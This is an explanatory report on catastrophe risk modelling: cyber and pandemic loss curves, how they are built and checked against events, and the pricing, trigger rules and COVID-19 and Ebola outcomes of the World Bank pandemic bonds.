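The chance that 20 years pass without a true 1-in-200 loss is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. Even a 1-in-50 loss would not occur in two-thirds of 20-year periods.

CyberCube puts the yearly chance of a $25 billion loss at 2%, while the other vendors put it at 0.5%. An insurer choosing between these estimates would learn little from 20 years without such a loss, because that outcome is only about 1.4 times as likely at 0.5% as at 2%. It would take 91 years without one to favour the lower rate by four to one, but a single such loss would immediately favour the higher rate by four to one.

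Stephen Clark, who manages Guidewire's cyber product, rightly argues in *Behind the Firewall* that each year without a major event is also evidence, but one such year shifts the odds between these two rates by only 1.5%. The years also aren't comparable. Companies barely used commercial cloud services 20 years ago, so the absence of a cloud catastrophe then is no evidence about the chance of one now.

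Hurricane modellers have the same difficulty with the tail. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* says that a mild year such as 2025 "carries little signal" against a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years. But Verisk can check the middle of its curve. It models an average insured property loss from natural catastrophes of $171 billion a year worldwide, and actual losses have exceeded $100 billion for six years in a row.

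Cyber vendors could allow a similar check by publishing their losses at short return periods. A 1-in-10-year loss has only a 12% chance of not occurring in 20 years, so experience could show that a model was badly wrong about it. A model that passed this check could still be wrong about rarer, larger losses.

### What cyber catastrophe bonds show

Insurers can pass on their largest cyber losses by selling catastrophe bonds to investors, who have to decide how far to trust the models. According to Johansmeyer, such investors were providing more than $1 billion of cyber cover at one point in 2023. The insurer Beazley had arranged several private bonds under the name Cairney, and three bonds that investors could at least nominally trade, Long Walk Re, PoleStar Re and East Lane Re VII, came to market by the end of that year. At least ten fund managers had taken on some cyber risk, but others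 held back partly because they trusted cyber models less than property models. In Insurance Insider's *Divergence in cyber modelling behind cyber re capacity shortage*, the broker Gallagher Re called more credible models vital for bringing in new capital.

Investors compare a bond's spread, which is the interest it pays above a safe rate, with its expected loss, which is the share of principal that a model predicts they will lose in an average year. Suppose a bond pays a spread of 6% and loses all its principal if the industry's cyber losses exceed $20 billion in a year. Its expected loss on the worldwide curves above is about 0.5% a year with Moody's model, about 0.65% with Cyence's (interpolating between its two published points) and more than 2% with CyberCube's. The spread is 12 times the expected loss on Moody's curve but less than three times on CyberCube's, so the same spread could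 look generous or rather low depending on the model.

A high spread may partly reflect investors' distrust of the models, but it also includes payment for bearing risk, as insurance premiums do. Separating the two would require comparing cyber bonds with property bonds that have the same expected loss and similar terms. Even then, some of the difference in spread could arise because cyber bonds are new and thinly traded.

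The bonds cover events much larger than the recent ones. Willard reports that Euler ILS expected the Microsoft 365 loss to be well below the level at which investors begin to lose principal. Investors therefore rely on the part of the curve that real events have not tested.

### The modellers' defence

Johansmeyer approached six modelling companies and interviewed five people anonymously for 30 minutes each. Two worked at large vendors, two worked at start-ups, and the fifth had left a vendor that no longer sold cyber models. All five said that the lack of past catastrophes forced them to extrapolate. The former employee was the most critical, saying that models with so little in common made one "question everything".

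The other vendors put much of the blame on their customers. One start-up modeller believed that insurers were "scapegoating" the models. Insurers and reinsurers hold claims data that could improve the estimates, but they share little of it, then reject results that don't match their expectations. Vendors can't easily win their trust, because adjusting a model to please customers would make it less trustworthy. Vendors also guard their methods, for the same commercial reason that insurers guard their claims data.

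One company avoided some of these problems by modelling only how likely certain extreme events are, not the insured losses they cause. It showed clients step by step how the model worked, and its representative said they slowly came to trust it. This supports the case for openness, though clients can also come to trust a model that is wrong.

The interviewees had an interest in defending their products, as Johansmeyer acknowledges, and he did not test whether the models are accurate. Their complaint about data is still reasonable. Claims records would help vendors estimate what an attack costs a company of a given size, and policy wordings would show which of those costs insurers have agreed to pay. Neither would show how often a cloud provider will fail for a week. Johansmeyer thinks the industry can improve data sharing but can only wait for more precedents to accumulate.

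## How pandemic models produce a loss curve

Unlike cyber modellers, pandemic modellers have a record of real catastrophes to work from. Influenza pandemics have occurred fairly regularly since at least the sixteenth century, and the one in 1918 killed between 20 million and 100 million people. But there have been only a few per century, and conditions have changed since 1918, when people had no antibiotics or flu vaccines and did not travel by air. Modellers therefore use the record to set the inputs of a simulation, as hurricane modellers do.

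AIR, RMS and Metabiota, an epidemic specialist, all built pandemic models. AIR's first model covered only influenza and had over 18,000 simulated events, according to Artemis. The version the World Bank chose when designing its pandemic bonds covered nine pathogens (Artemis, *AIR selected for World Bank pandemic facility, enhances risk model*). It simulated a million outbreaks day by day across 24,000 municipalities, and an outbreak lasted 15 to 18 months on average (Euromoney, *Saving the world, one bond at a time*).

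Metabiota's modellers have published the most. In 2017, Madhav and co-authors published a curve for influenza deaths. Several of them later worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and revised the curve. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, gives the new numbers. It is a chapter in Sharma's *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, whose annexes describe the method. The AIR and Metabiota models are not wholly independent, since Nita Madhav was a senior scientist at AIR when it released its first pandemic model.

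### From one infection to a death toll

The modellers first decide how often outbreaks start. For influenza, they draw the gap between pandemics from a distribution with an average of about 30 years, under which a pandemic becomes more likely the longer the world has gone without one. For coronaviruses similar to the one that caused SARS in 2003, they use a Poisson process, in which the chance of an outbreak doesn't depend on the time since the last one. Its rate is 0.1142857 outbreaks a year, or 4/35, which looks like a count of four outbreaks in 35 years. If so, the count is small enough to be compatible with a true rate anywhere from one outbreak in 32 years to one in three and a half years.

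Each simulated outbreak begins with one infected person. The modellers choose the location using maps of where people come into contact with animals that carry such viruses. As a result, 34% of simulated influenza outbreaks start in Asia and 18% in Africa.

The model divides the world into thousands of local populations and tracks how many people in each are susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered or dead. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If people stay infectious for *D* days and a share *I*/*N* of the local population is infectious, a susceptible person's chance of infection that day is roughly

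(*R*/*D*) × (*I*/*N*).

If *R* is 2, people are infectious for four days and 1% of the population is infectious, a susceptible person has a 0.5% chance of being infected each day. The model then moves some exposed and infectious people between populations, using airline passenger numbers and estimates of commuting. According to *Pandemic Influenza*, AIR Worldwide's influenza model has the same basic structure.

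For influenza, *R* starts between 1 and 3, and 73% of simulated pandemics have a value between 1.7 and 2.1. The share of infected people who die ranges from 0.017% to 29%, and the modellers draw it from a very skewed distribution.

The last input is the public response. An index scores more than 200 countries and territories on how well they could detect and contain an epidemic. After a delay, *R* falls over two weeks to a lower value, and a vaccine may follow. For influenza, the response starts after 4 to 12 weeks and cuts *R* by only 3% to 10%, and no vaccine arrives in the first 180 days. A simulated influenza pandemic therefore spreads almost unchecked for six months. These assumptions may be too pessimistic, because in 2020 and 2021 Australia, Japan and New Zealand suppressed COVID-19 so well that fewer people died there than usual.

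The annexes describe two simulated outbreaks in detail:

| | First outbreak | Second outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in | Canada | Türkiye |
| *R* at the start | 1.68 | 1.72 |
| *R* after the response | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Share of infected people who die | 1.74% | 4.54% |
| Infections | 686 million | 1.8 billion |
| Deaths | 12.3 million | 83.3 million |

The two viruses spread almost equally fast at first, but the second kills 6.8 times as many people, because it infects 2.6 times as many and kills 2.6 times as large a share of those it infects. Most of the difference in infections probably comes from *R* after the response, which determines whether the outbreak grows (above 1) or shrinks (below 1). Health authorities also detect the second outbreak later, after 25 deaths instead of 5.

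### Which inputs control the tail

In a simplified example, a virus that infects 30% of 8 billion people and kills 0.5% of those infected causes 12 million deaths. If it kills 2%, it causes 48 million. The 1918 virus infected about 30% of the world and killed up to 2.5% of those who fell ill, according to Lloyd's 2008 report *Pandemic*. The same rates today would mean up to about 60 million deaths.

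In a well-mixed population with no response and no prior immunity, the share *z* that eventually catches the disease depends on *R* through the equation *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*). A share of 30% corresponds to an *R* of about 1.19.

| *R* | Share infected | Deaths if 0.05% die | Deaths if 0.5% die | Deaths if 2% die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 30% | 1.2m | 12m | 48m |
| 1.5 | 58% | 2.3m | 23m | 93m |
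| 2 | 80% | 3.2m | 32m | 127m |
| 3 | 94% | 3.8m | 38m | 150m |

When *R* is near 1, a small change in transmission has a large effect on the number of people infected, so governments' responses can move an event a long way along the curve. Above 2, few people are left to infect, and raising *R* from 2 to 3 adds only 18% to the deaths. At the same fatality rate, infecting everyone would cause slightly more than three times the deaths of the 30% event, whereas influenza fatality rates in the Ginkgo model vary by a factor of 1,700. The far end of the curve therefore depends mainly on how often the modellers' simulations include a very deadly virus, and the 1918 pandemic is the main evidence for that frequency.

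The Ginkgo team tested how strongly each input affects the number of infections rather than deaths, so the tests could not show the effect of fatality. The correlation with infections was 0.41 for the starting value of *R*, 0.18 for its value after the response and 0.002 for the timing of the response. The accompanying text in Sharma calls response timing "strongly influential", which contradicts the table.

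Fatality and spread also affect each other through people's behaviour. Madhav and colleagues warn that a very severe pandemic could lead to mass quarantines and end up milder than the model predicts, or cause social collapse and end up much worse. No pandemic in the modern record was severe enough to show which is more likely.

### The published curves

The revised curve comes from 100,000 simulated years, ranked by the total deaths from outbreaks that start in each year.

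| Return period | Deaths from respiratory pandemics | Sampling interval (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5.6m | 4.3m–7.7m |
| 50 years | 35m | 30m–42m |
| 100 years | 68m | 58m–80m |
| 200 years | 110m | 100m–140m |
| 500 years | 170m | 150m–200m |
| 1,000 years | 220m | 190m–300m |

On this curve, the 12-million-death event is about a 1-in-26-year event, and the 48-million-death event about 1-in-70. Deaths average 2.5 million a year. Influenza causes 1.6 million of these and coronaviruses 890,000. Ebola and similar fevers, which the team modelled separately, add 26,000. Outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4% of the simulated events but cause 68% of the deaths.

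The 2017 influenza curve was much lower. It gave a 1% yearly chance of nearly 6 million deaths, an average of 230,000 deaths a year, and a chance below 0.02% of a pandemic with a death rate like that of 1918. The lowest estimate for 1918, adjusted to today's population, is about 87 million deaths, and a pandemic that size is roughly a 1-in-140 event on the revised curve. AIR's figures fall between the two curves. Churney and Ma describe an event in AIR's catalogue with 22.8 million deaths and a loss that has a return period of about 100 years.

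The 1-in-100 death toll rose elevenfold between the two editions because the inputs changed. The new edition's sampling interval is only about 15% either way, but it covers only the sampling of simulated years, not uncertainty about the inputs.

Madhav and colleagues say they added coronaviruses, new data, unreported deaths and population changes. Adding coronaviruses cannot explain why the influenza average rose sevenfold, and neither can the published inputs. The influenza fatality distribution in the annexes averages at most about 0.3%. The revised average of 1.6 million influenza deaths a year, with one pandemic every 30 years, implies 48 million deaths per pandemic. At a 0.3% fatality rate, a pandemic would kill only about 23 million people even if it infected all 7.8 billion. The distribution fits the 2017 estimate of 7.3 million deaths per pandemic much better. The annexes may contain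 an old distribution or omit a later adjustment, but outsiders cannot check because the model code is proprietary.

### Laboratory accidents and attacks

Neither Metabiota's event set nor Ginkgo's includes deliberate release. Madhav and co-authors left it out because historical data were scarce and the uncertainty was extreme. The revised version also explicitly excludes laboratory accidents, insect-borne diseases, bacterial diseases and pathogens unknown to science. These omissions are one reason the team calls its curve a lower bound.

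The team says that modellers could add accidental and deliberate releases, but would need to study the capabilities and strategies of terrorist groups and the safety practices of individual laboratories. For attacks, they could probably estimate frequency as cyber modellers do, from the number of attackers, how often they try and how often they succeed. For accidents, they could start from the number of laboratories and the rate at which workers become infected. Once a release has started an outbreak, the rest of the model could simulate it like a natural one, if the pathogen's properties were within the ranges already modelled.

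Even a low rate of releases could matter at the far end of the curve. Suppose, for illustration, that releases killing more than 220 million people happened at a rate of 0.1% a year. The yearly chance of such a death toll would double from 0.1% to 0.2%, but the chance of at least 10 million deaths would rise only from 4.2% to 4.3%. A modeller would also have to avoid counting accidents twice, because a rate fitted to the historical record already includes any laboratory accident that caused a past pandemic.

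### From deaths to insurance claims

Life insurers pay when policyholders die, so their loss depends on who dies as well as how many. In the AIR event with 22.8 million deaths, life insurers worldwide lose $76.2 billion, or about $3,300 per death, presumably because most of the victims have small policies or none. US health insurers lose another $64.2 billion. At $3,300 per death, the event with 12 million deaths would cost life insurers $40 billion and the one with 48 million would cost $160 billion. But the 1918 virus was unusually deadly for people aged 20 to 40, who are more likely than people in their eighties to have dependants and a life insurance policy. A similar age pattern would raise the cost per death.

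AIR has also run the 1918 virus through its model, assuming modern medicine and transport (AIR Worldwide, *What the 1918 Flu Pandemic Can Teach Today's Insurers*). Its brochure, *The AIR Pandemic Model*, says such a virus could cost life insurers more than $50 billion, while Euromoney reports AIR's figure as "up to $50 billion".

European insurers must hold capital against a sudden rise in deaths. The Solvency II standard formula adds 0.15 percentage points to the yearly death rate at every age, according to the actuarial firm Milliman. An insurer with a million policies of €100,000 each would have 1,500 extra deaths and pay €150 million, less any reserves it had already set aside for those 1,500 policies. The 12 million event kills the same share of the population. The formula's increase is supposed to be a 1-in-200 stress, which was reasonable on the 2017 curve, where the 1-in-100 pandemic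 killed 0.08% of the world. On the revised curve, the 1-in-200 pandemic kills about 1.5%, ten times the stress. Europeans would probably fare better than the world average, but the revised model's average death rate for the region that includes western Europe is only 28% lower.

Milliman also points out that the flat stress does not resemble COVID-19, whose victims were mostly old or already ill. Insurers that use their own models often estimate the frequency and severity of pandemics separately. Some studies have estimated a return period of 100 to 200 years for the 1918 pandemic.

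Insurers can pass some of this risk to investors through mortality bonds, which are catastrophe bonds that pay the insurer if deaths rise far enough. The payout usually depends on an index built from official death statistics. For example, investors might start to lose principal when the index is 10% above normal and lose all of it at 30%, so they would lose half at 20%. According to Euromoney, insurers issued about $3.5 billion of these bonds between 2003 and 2017, including one from Axa in 2015 that covered France, Japan and the United States. No pandemic had triggered a payout by then.

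Business interruption is harder to model because the loss depends on the wording of the policy. Standard cover pays for income lost after physical damage, such as a fire, and an order to close a restaurant causes no physical damage. Some policies had extensions for infectious disease or government closures, and insurers and customers disputed what these covered. Lloyd's had warned in 2008 that a pandemic could lead to claims for business interruption, cancelled events and medical malpractice, and that some policies "may not have been written with such claims in mind". It advised insurers to clarify their wording and noted that caps on pandemic losses could limit their exposure.

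Insurers also have a strong reason to exclude the risk, because a lockdown can close businesses in every region at once. The Geneva Association (2020) estimated that the world lost $4.5 trillion of output in 2020 and found that business continuity insurance covered less than 1% of it. Firms can buy special epidemic cover, but *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) describes two products that pay out only if an outbreak meets set conditions and the firm proves its own loss.

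### The average yearly cost

Estimates of the average yearly cost of pandemics vary mainly because they count different things. The World Bank estimates that moderately severe to severe pandemics cost an average of 0.7% of global income a year (Euromoney prints this as "$570 million", which must mean billion). Lost output could explain only a small part of that, since a pandemic that cost 5% of world output once every 50 years would average 0.1% a year.

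Most of the rest would have to be the value placed on lives lost. The economist Fan and her co-authors use this approach. They multiply the yearly risk of a pandemic by its severity and compare the result with a world that has no pandemic risk. Madhav's 2017 chapter reports that deaths account for most of the expected loss in the Fan team's work.

Estimates of lost output alone also vary. The 2017 chapter cites a World Bank simulation in which a severe pandemic cuts world output by about 5%. It also cites a British study that gives losses of 1% for a mild pandemic and 3% to 4% for a severe one. In the simulation, people avoiding travel, restaurants and work caused more of the loss than illness and death.

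The average annual death estimates also leave out some harms. The 2017 estimate of 230,000 deaths a year covers only deaths from influenza and pneumonia, and including indirect deaths, such as those caused by overwhelmed hospitals, could raise it above 520,000. The revised estimate of 2.5 million includes unreported deaths from the disease but excludes indirect deaths, long-term illness and economic damage. It also excludes deaths after the pandemic ends, even if the virus keeps circulating.

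### COVID-19 as a test

Officially reported COVID-19 deaths reached 6.5 million by the end of 2022. On the 2017 curve, an influenza pandemic of that size was slightly rarer than 1-in-100. A 1-in-100 event has a 3% chance of happening in any three years. The chapter expected coronaviruses to cause less harm than influenza because they usually needed closer and longer contact to spread. That expectation was wrong for COVID-19, but the death toll was within the range the curve allowed.

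After the COVID-19 pandemic, Madhav and colleagues used reported deaths to estimate the yearly chance of a similar death toll at 2% to 3%, a return period of 33 to 50 years. They also say that 11 million to 12 million direct deaths in 2020 and 2021 would be consistent with the World Health Organization's estimates. A pandemic that large has a return period of about 25 years on their curve of total deaths. Neither figure tests the revised model, because its builders already knew about COVID-19.

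The spread of the virus is easier to check. In a simulation of the 2009 influenza pandemic, cases in most countries peaked within a few weeks of the real dates. The modelled deaths matched published estimates less well in poorer countries, possibly because those countries had failed to record many deaths. These checks support the travel and transmission parts of the model, but not its estimate of how often severe pandemics occur.

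Forecasts made during the pandemic were uncertain even though the virus was known. On 19 March 2020, AIR expected between 800,000 and 2.9 million cases by the start of April (Goyder, 2020, *Covid-19 deaths could range from 10,000 to 30,500*). The Society of Actuaries (2021) gave life insurers a benchmark of 0.7 deaths per 1,000 Americans, based on data up to September 2020. By the end of 2021, the reported toll was 2.5 per 1,000. Excess deaths, which include unreported and indirect deaths, were 2.8 per 1,000 over two years, or about 0.14% of the population a year. That is nearly the size of the European one-year stress, two years running, although people with life insurance tend to be healthier than average.

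Estimates of the economic loss were less accurate. The World Bank had estimated that a pandemic like that of 1918 might cost up to 5% of world output. COVID-19 cost about that much in 2020 alone, though its reported deaths, as a share of population, were less than a tenth of the 1918 toll. A model that scaled lost output with deaths would have missed most of that loss.

The insured loss is harder to compare with the models. Aon's *COVID-19 losses per geography and risk class*, written while claims were still arriving, gives a best estimate of $40 billion to $60 billion across many kinds of insurance. Some insurers feared a loss nearer $100 billion, and lawsuits could delay the final figure by five years. Scaling AIR's event down to 11.5 million deaths gives about $38 billion for life insurance alone, but the actual life insurance loss was probably well below that because COVID-19 mostly killed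 older people.

Insurers also leave pandemics out of their broadest loss curves. Verisk (2020) estimated the 1-in-100 total for worldwide insured losses at nearly $301 billion, but excluded its own pandemic and cyber models. Aon's estimate for COVID-19 is 13% to 20% of that total, so adding pandemics could raise the combined curve noticeably, depending on how often the modeller expects them.

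## Trigger, price and payout of the World Bank pandemic bonds

AIR's pandemic model had its most public use in July 2017, when the World Bank issued bonds whose buyers would lose money if an epidemic grew large enough. AIR estimated the probability of such an epidemic, and investors set the price for taking on the risk. Over the next three years, Ebola and COVID-19 both tested the bonds' payout terms.

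The bonds were part of the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which the World Bank set up after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, and donors were slow to respond. The Center for Global Development commentary *A Good Idea Executed Badly* cites World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. In the World Bank's *First-ever insurance and pandemic bonds will save lives and protect economies* (2016), Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, promised to get money and experts to outbreaks "before they spin out of control".

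### What the bonds covered

The facility had two parts. Its cash window held donated money that a steering body could spend at its discretion. Its insurance window consisted of $320 million of catastrophe bonds and $105 million of swaps, contracts that paid out on the same conditions as the bonds. Both came in two classes:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225m | $95m |
| Swaps | $50m | $55m |
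| Diseases | New influenza viruses, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and Marburg, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Largest loss from a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |
| Modelled chance of any loss | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Interest above LIBOR | 6.50% | 11.10% |

LIBOR was the benchmark rate at which banks lent to each other. The bonds were due to mature in July 2020.

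No single outbreak could release the full $425 million. An influenza outbreak could release at most the $275 million in Class A. A coronavirus outbreak could release at most $195.84 million, made up of all $150 million of Class B and a sixth of Class A.

The beneficiaries were members of the International Development Association (IDA), the arm of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. They paid nothing for the cover, because Japan and Germany initially funded the premiums (World Bank, 2017). Australia later joined the donors, and the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) puts total premiums at $107.2 million. Specialist catastrophe-bond investors bought 62% of Class A, while pension funds were the largest buyers of the riskier Class B, with 42%.

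### Price against expected loss

A bond's attachment probability is the chance that investors lose anything. Verisk's *Catbond information* measures this probability and the expected loss over a "defined period", which need not be a year. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, the source of the modelled figures in the table, does not give the period. Yearly figures are the market convention, and a slide from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2014) gives expected losses and coupons as yearly figures.

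The numbers themselves also point to a yearly reading. Let *f* and *c* be the chances that influenza and a coronavirus trigger Class A. If influenza takes all of the principal and a coronavirus takes a sixth, then

*f* + *c* = 4.92% and *f* + *c*/6 = 3.57%,

so *f* is about 3.3% and *c* about 1.6%. A yearly chance of 3.3% means one influenza payout in 30 years, which is also the average gap between influenza pandemics in the Ginkgo model. If the figures covered the whole three-year term, influenza would trigger the bonds only once in about 90 years, and more than half of all influenza pandemics would have to miss a trigger whose size test was only 5,000 confirmed infections in 42 days. The figures are therefore almost certainly yearly. Over three years, Class A had about a 14% chance of a loss and Class B about a 26% chance.

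The World Bank gives the final price as interest of 6.50% and 11.10% above LIBOR, while Artemis' *World Bank adds $105m of pandemic swaps* (2017) gives "risk margins" of 6.9% and 11.5%. The 0.4-point gap is probably because the World Bank could borrow at slightly below LIBOR on debt that carried no pandemic risk. The risk margin is the better figure to compare with expected loss, since it is the price of the insurance alone.

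On that basis, Class A investors received 1.9 times the expected loss and Class B investors 1.5 times. If the swaps cost the same as the bonds, the $425 million of cover cost about $36 million a year, which matches the figure in the Center for Global Development commentary. The expected payout was about $21 million a year. On AIR's figures, donors could expect to get back roughly $60 million of the $107 million they paid over three years.

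Bond prices give some evidence about whether a model's estimates are right, because buyers have money at stake. If investors expected at least to break even, they believed that the expected loss on Class B was below 11.5% a year. The price doesn't show how far below, because part of it pays investors for bearing risk, as with cyber bonds. Demand was strong enough for the World Bank to cut the Class B margin from an initial 12.25–13%, which suggests that buyers thought AIR's figure was about right or too high. But investors also relied on AIR's analysis, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that it was accurate.

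Prices after the sale are even harder to interpret. In late February 2020, bids for Class B averaged 45 to 55 cents on the dollar. A coronavirus payout would wipe out the class, so, ignoring the remaining interest, that price implied roughly even odds of a payout. By 2 March some bids were as low as 5 cents. But Class A, which could lose at most 16.67% of its principal to a coronavirus, was drawing bids of 75 to 80 cents, less than the 83 cents that would remain after the largest coronavirus payout. Those bids seem to reflect a shortage of buyers rather than an estimate of the risk.

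### The payout rule

The bonds had a parametric trigger, meaning that payouts depended on measured quantities, here case and death counts reported by the WHO. Most insurance instead pays for losses that the customer can prove, which requires an assessment and often leads to a dispute. A parametric trigger can make payouts much faster. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean regional insurance scheme announced within hours that it would pay, because its payout depended mainly on the earthquake's magnitude.

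The drawback is basis risk, the chance that a payout does not match the loss it was meant to cover. A rule can fail to pay for a serious event, or pay for a minor one. Madhav and colleagues give an example in which reasonable people would disagree about whether the rule worked. A policy pays for the containment of Nipah virus once 20 people have died. Forty people catch the disease, 19 die within three weeks, and the last patient dies a week later, triggering the payout when the outbreak is already over. Investors might feel cheated, but the government could use the money to cover what it had already spent on containment, or to watch for new cases.

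For a coronavirus, the World Bank's rule had these conditions:

1. At least 12 weeks had passed since the official start of the outbreak.
2. The rolling total of cases was at least 250.
3. Deaths in countries that borrow from the World Bank had reached 250 for Class B. Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* gives the figure for Class A as 2,500.
4. At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
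5. More than 20% of reported cases were confirmed.
6. The number of cases in borrowing countries was growing exponentially.

AIR, which had modelled the bonds, was also the calculation agent that decided whether an outbreak met the conditions. For the growth test, it used WHO data from each week and the following week, and published its result three days later.

The growth test was the hardest condition to check from outside. Madhav and colleagues say the method and data were not easily accessible, so nobody could quickly repeat the calculation. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, thinks some complexity was unavoidable because early case reports fluctuate and need smoothing. He suspects cost was one reason for the test, since each extra condition lowers the chance of a payout and therefore the premium. He doubts investors asked for it, because it made an unfamiliar bond even harder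 to value.

The test also pooled countries at different stages of an outbreak. Suppose weekly cases fall from 1,000 to 200 in the large country where the outbreak began, while cases in all other countries combined rise from 100 to 500. The pooled total falls from 1,100 to 700, even though cases outside the first country have risen fivefold.

### Ebola in the Congo

The tenth recorded Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo ran from 2018 to 2020 and killed almost 2,300 people. By December 2018, confirmed deaths had passed the level at which Class B would lose 30% of its principal, according to Artemis. By June 2019 there had been almost 1,400, enough for a 60% loss. That loss would have paid out $57 million from the bonds, or $90 million including the swaps if they followed the same scale.

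Investors lost nothing, because the rule required 20 deaths in a second country and Uganda had four. The Center for Global Development points out that more Ugandans could have died than the records show. However, reaching 20 would have taken 16 unrecorded deaths, and the four known ones occurred when a family crossed the border to seek treatment. Even with enough deaths, the outbreak would also have had to pass the growth test.

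Madhav and colleagues argue that critics of this outcome should have blamed the definition of the event more than the trigger. The World Bank had designed the insurance for epidemics in several countries, and this one stayed almost entirely in one. This describes the contract fairly but doesn't settle whether the border condition was sensible. Spread across borders is a sign that an epidemic might become a pandemic, but it is a much weaker guide to the cost of fighting the epidemic. An epidemic that kills 2,300 people in one country presumably takes about as much work to fight as one that kills 1,150 in each of two.

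The cash window did pay $50 million for this outbreak in 2019 and $11.4 million for the previous one in 2018. The money went to the WHO and UNICEF, and a steering body could approve it without waiting for any threshold to be met.

### COVID-19

The official start of the COVID-19 outbreak was 31 December 2019, the day China notified the WHO.

| Date | Event | Days since start |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2020 | Reported deaths reach 2,763, of which 2,715 are in China | 57 |
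| 27 February | Iran's government reports 26 deaths, over the threshold for a second country | 58 |
| 11 March | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic | 71 |
| 24 March | The 12-week wait ends | 84 |
| 9 April | News emerges that AIR's first calculation found no payout due | 100 |
| 16 April | AIR reports that all conditions were met as of 31 March | 107 |
| 24 April | $63.34m arrives from the swaps | 115 |
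| 15 May | $132.51m arrives from the bonds | 136 |
| 30 September | The last of the money has gone to recipient countries | 274 |

Next Finance had expected the bonds to pay on 24 March. In AIR's first calculation, the growth rate was not positive, apparently because cases in China, a World Bank borrower, had slowed so much. The second calculation covered 31 March to 13 April, and by then cases elsewhere were growing enough to pass the test.

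The failed growth test delayed the payout by only a week, because AIR could not have reported before about 9 April even if the first calculation had come out positive. The compulsory wait took up 84 of the 107 days, but abolishing it might not have released the money much sooner. When the outbreak met the conditions for deaths and spread in late February, China accounted for nearly all of the borrowing countries' cases and its epidemic was already slowing, so the growth test might well have failed then too. Meenan notes that the bonds might never have paid out if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

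Distribution was also slow. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* page records the bond money arriving on 15 May, but countries did not have all of it until the end of September. A faster trigger would not have shortened this stage. The steering body divided the $195.84 million among 64 countries by population and reported cases, with extra weight for fragile states. The average was about $3 million per country.

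The World Bank defends the timing of the payout by pointing out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62% of the world total, when the outbreak met the conditions. That count dates from 31 March, more than three weeks before any money arrived, and includes only cases that countries had detected. Meenan adds that those cases came from 59 countries, a clear sign of a widespread crisis.

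### A wrong curve or a wrong rule

Neither outbreak shows that AIR's loss curve was wrong. To estimate the expected loss on a bond like this, a modeller applies the payout rule to each simulated outbreak and records zero when any condition fails. A simulated epidemic that killed 2,300 people in one country would therefore be recorded as zero. The 7.74% expected loss on Class B already accounts for such cases. Even if AIR had estimated the rate of Congo-like epidemics exactly, the bonds would still have paid the Congo nothing.

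Three years is also too short to test the curve, just as a few quiet years are too short to test a cyber model. AIR's figures gave Class B a 26% chance of a payout during its term, and it did pay out. If the true yearly chance had been 20% instead of 9.44%, the chance over three years would have been 49%. That is less than twice as high, so the payout is only weak evidence for the higher rate. The coronavirus payout from Class A was more surprising, with a chance of about 5% over the term.

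The two cases need different remedies. If outbreaks happen more often than the model assumes, the modeller has to change the event rates, and investors will charge more for the same contract. If the trigger rule excludes outbreaks that donors want to cover, donors can rewrite it and run the same simulated outbreaks through the new version, but they would have to pay for the extra cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dropping the border condition added 1.5 percentage points to Class B's expected loss. If the ratio of risk margin to expected loss stayed the same, the risk margin would rise from 11.5% to about 13.7%, which would add $3.3 million a year to the price of $150 million of cover.

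A change in case reporting can change the payout even if the disease spreads in the same way. A country that expects money when it records enough cases has a reason to test more, which makes a payout more likely than a model based on past reporting would predict. Madhav and colleagues doubt that this effect is large, because good surveillance costs more than most of these payouts are worth. They also mention the risk that a government might hold back on control measures as the threshold approaches, though they think a half-hearted response is more plausible than a deliberate decision to hold back.

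### The case against the bonds, and the defence

Alloway (2020) collected most of the criticisms for Bloomberg in *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*. Olga Jonas, an economist who worked at the World Bank for more than three decades, believes the conditions were deliberately late and convoluted to reduce the probability of a payout. The prospectus ran to 386 pages. One fund manager who bought the bonds complained that investors were used to analysing property claims and had never studied how the WHO responds to outbreaks.

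Ivo Menzinger of the reinsurer Swiss Re, which helped design the bonds, replied that a first attempt is never perfect and that the idea of arranging money in advance under fixed rules still holds. Another defence is that the insurance was meant to fill the gap between the initial response and large-scale relief, as the World Bank described it, and not to stop outbreaks at the first case. But Kim had told an audience in 2017 that cash would go out "with the first case", which only the cash window could have done. A lawyer quoted by Alloway thought that this sort of marketing caused much of the disappointment.

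Defenders of the bonds can point out that donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out $195.84 million. Class B investors lost all their principal after earning about a third of it in interest. Class A investors probably came out slightly ahead, since three years of interest at 6.5% above LIBOR is worth more than the 16.67% of principal they lost. Alloway puts the total interest on the bonds at $96 million, but part of that was LIBOR interest, which the World Bank would have paid on any borrowing.

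The Center for Global Development replies that the payout doesn't show the bonds were a good purchase, just as a winning lottery ticket doesn't show that buying it was a good bet. Paying more than the expected payout can make sense for someone who could not bear the loss, as with fire insurance on a house. The World Bank could easily have borne this loss, since its yearly disbursements had changed by more than the insured amount in eight of the previous nine years. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, compared the scheme to insuring his toaster. Jonas adds that the World Bank already had billions of dollars in emergency funds at IDA and did not need to pay investors to have money ready.

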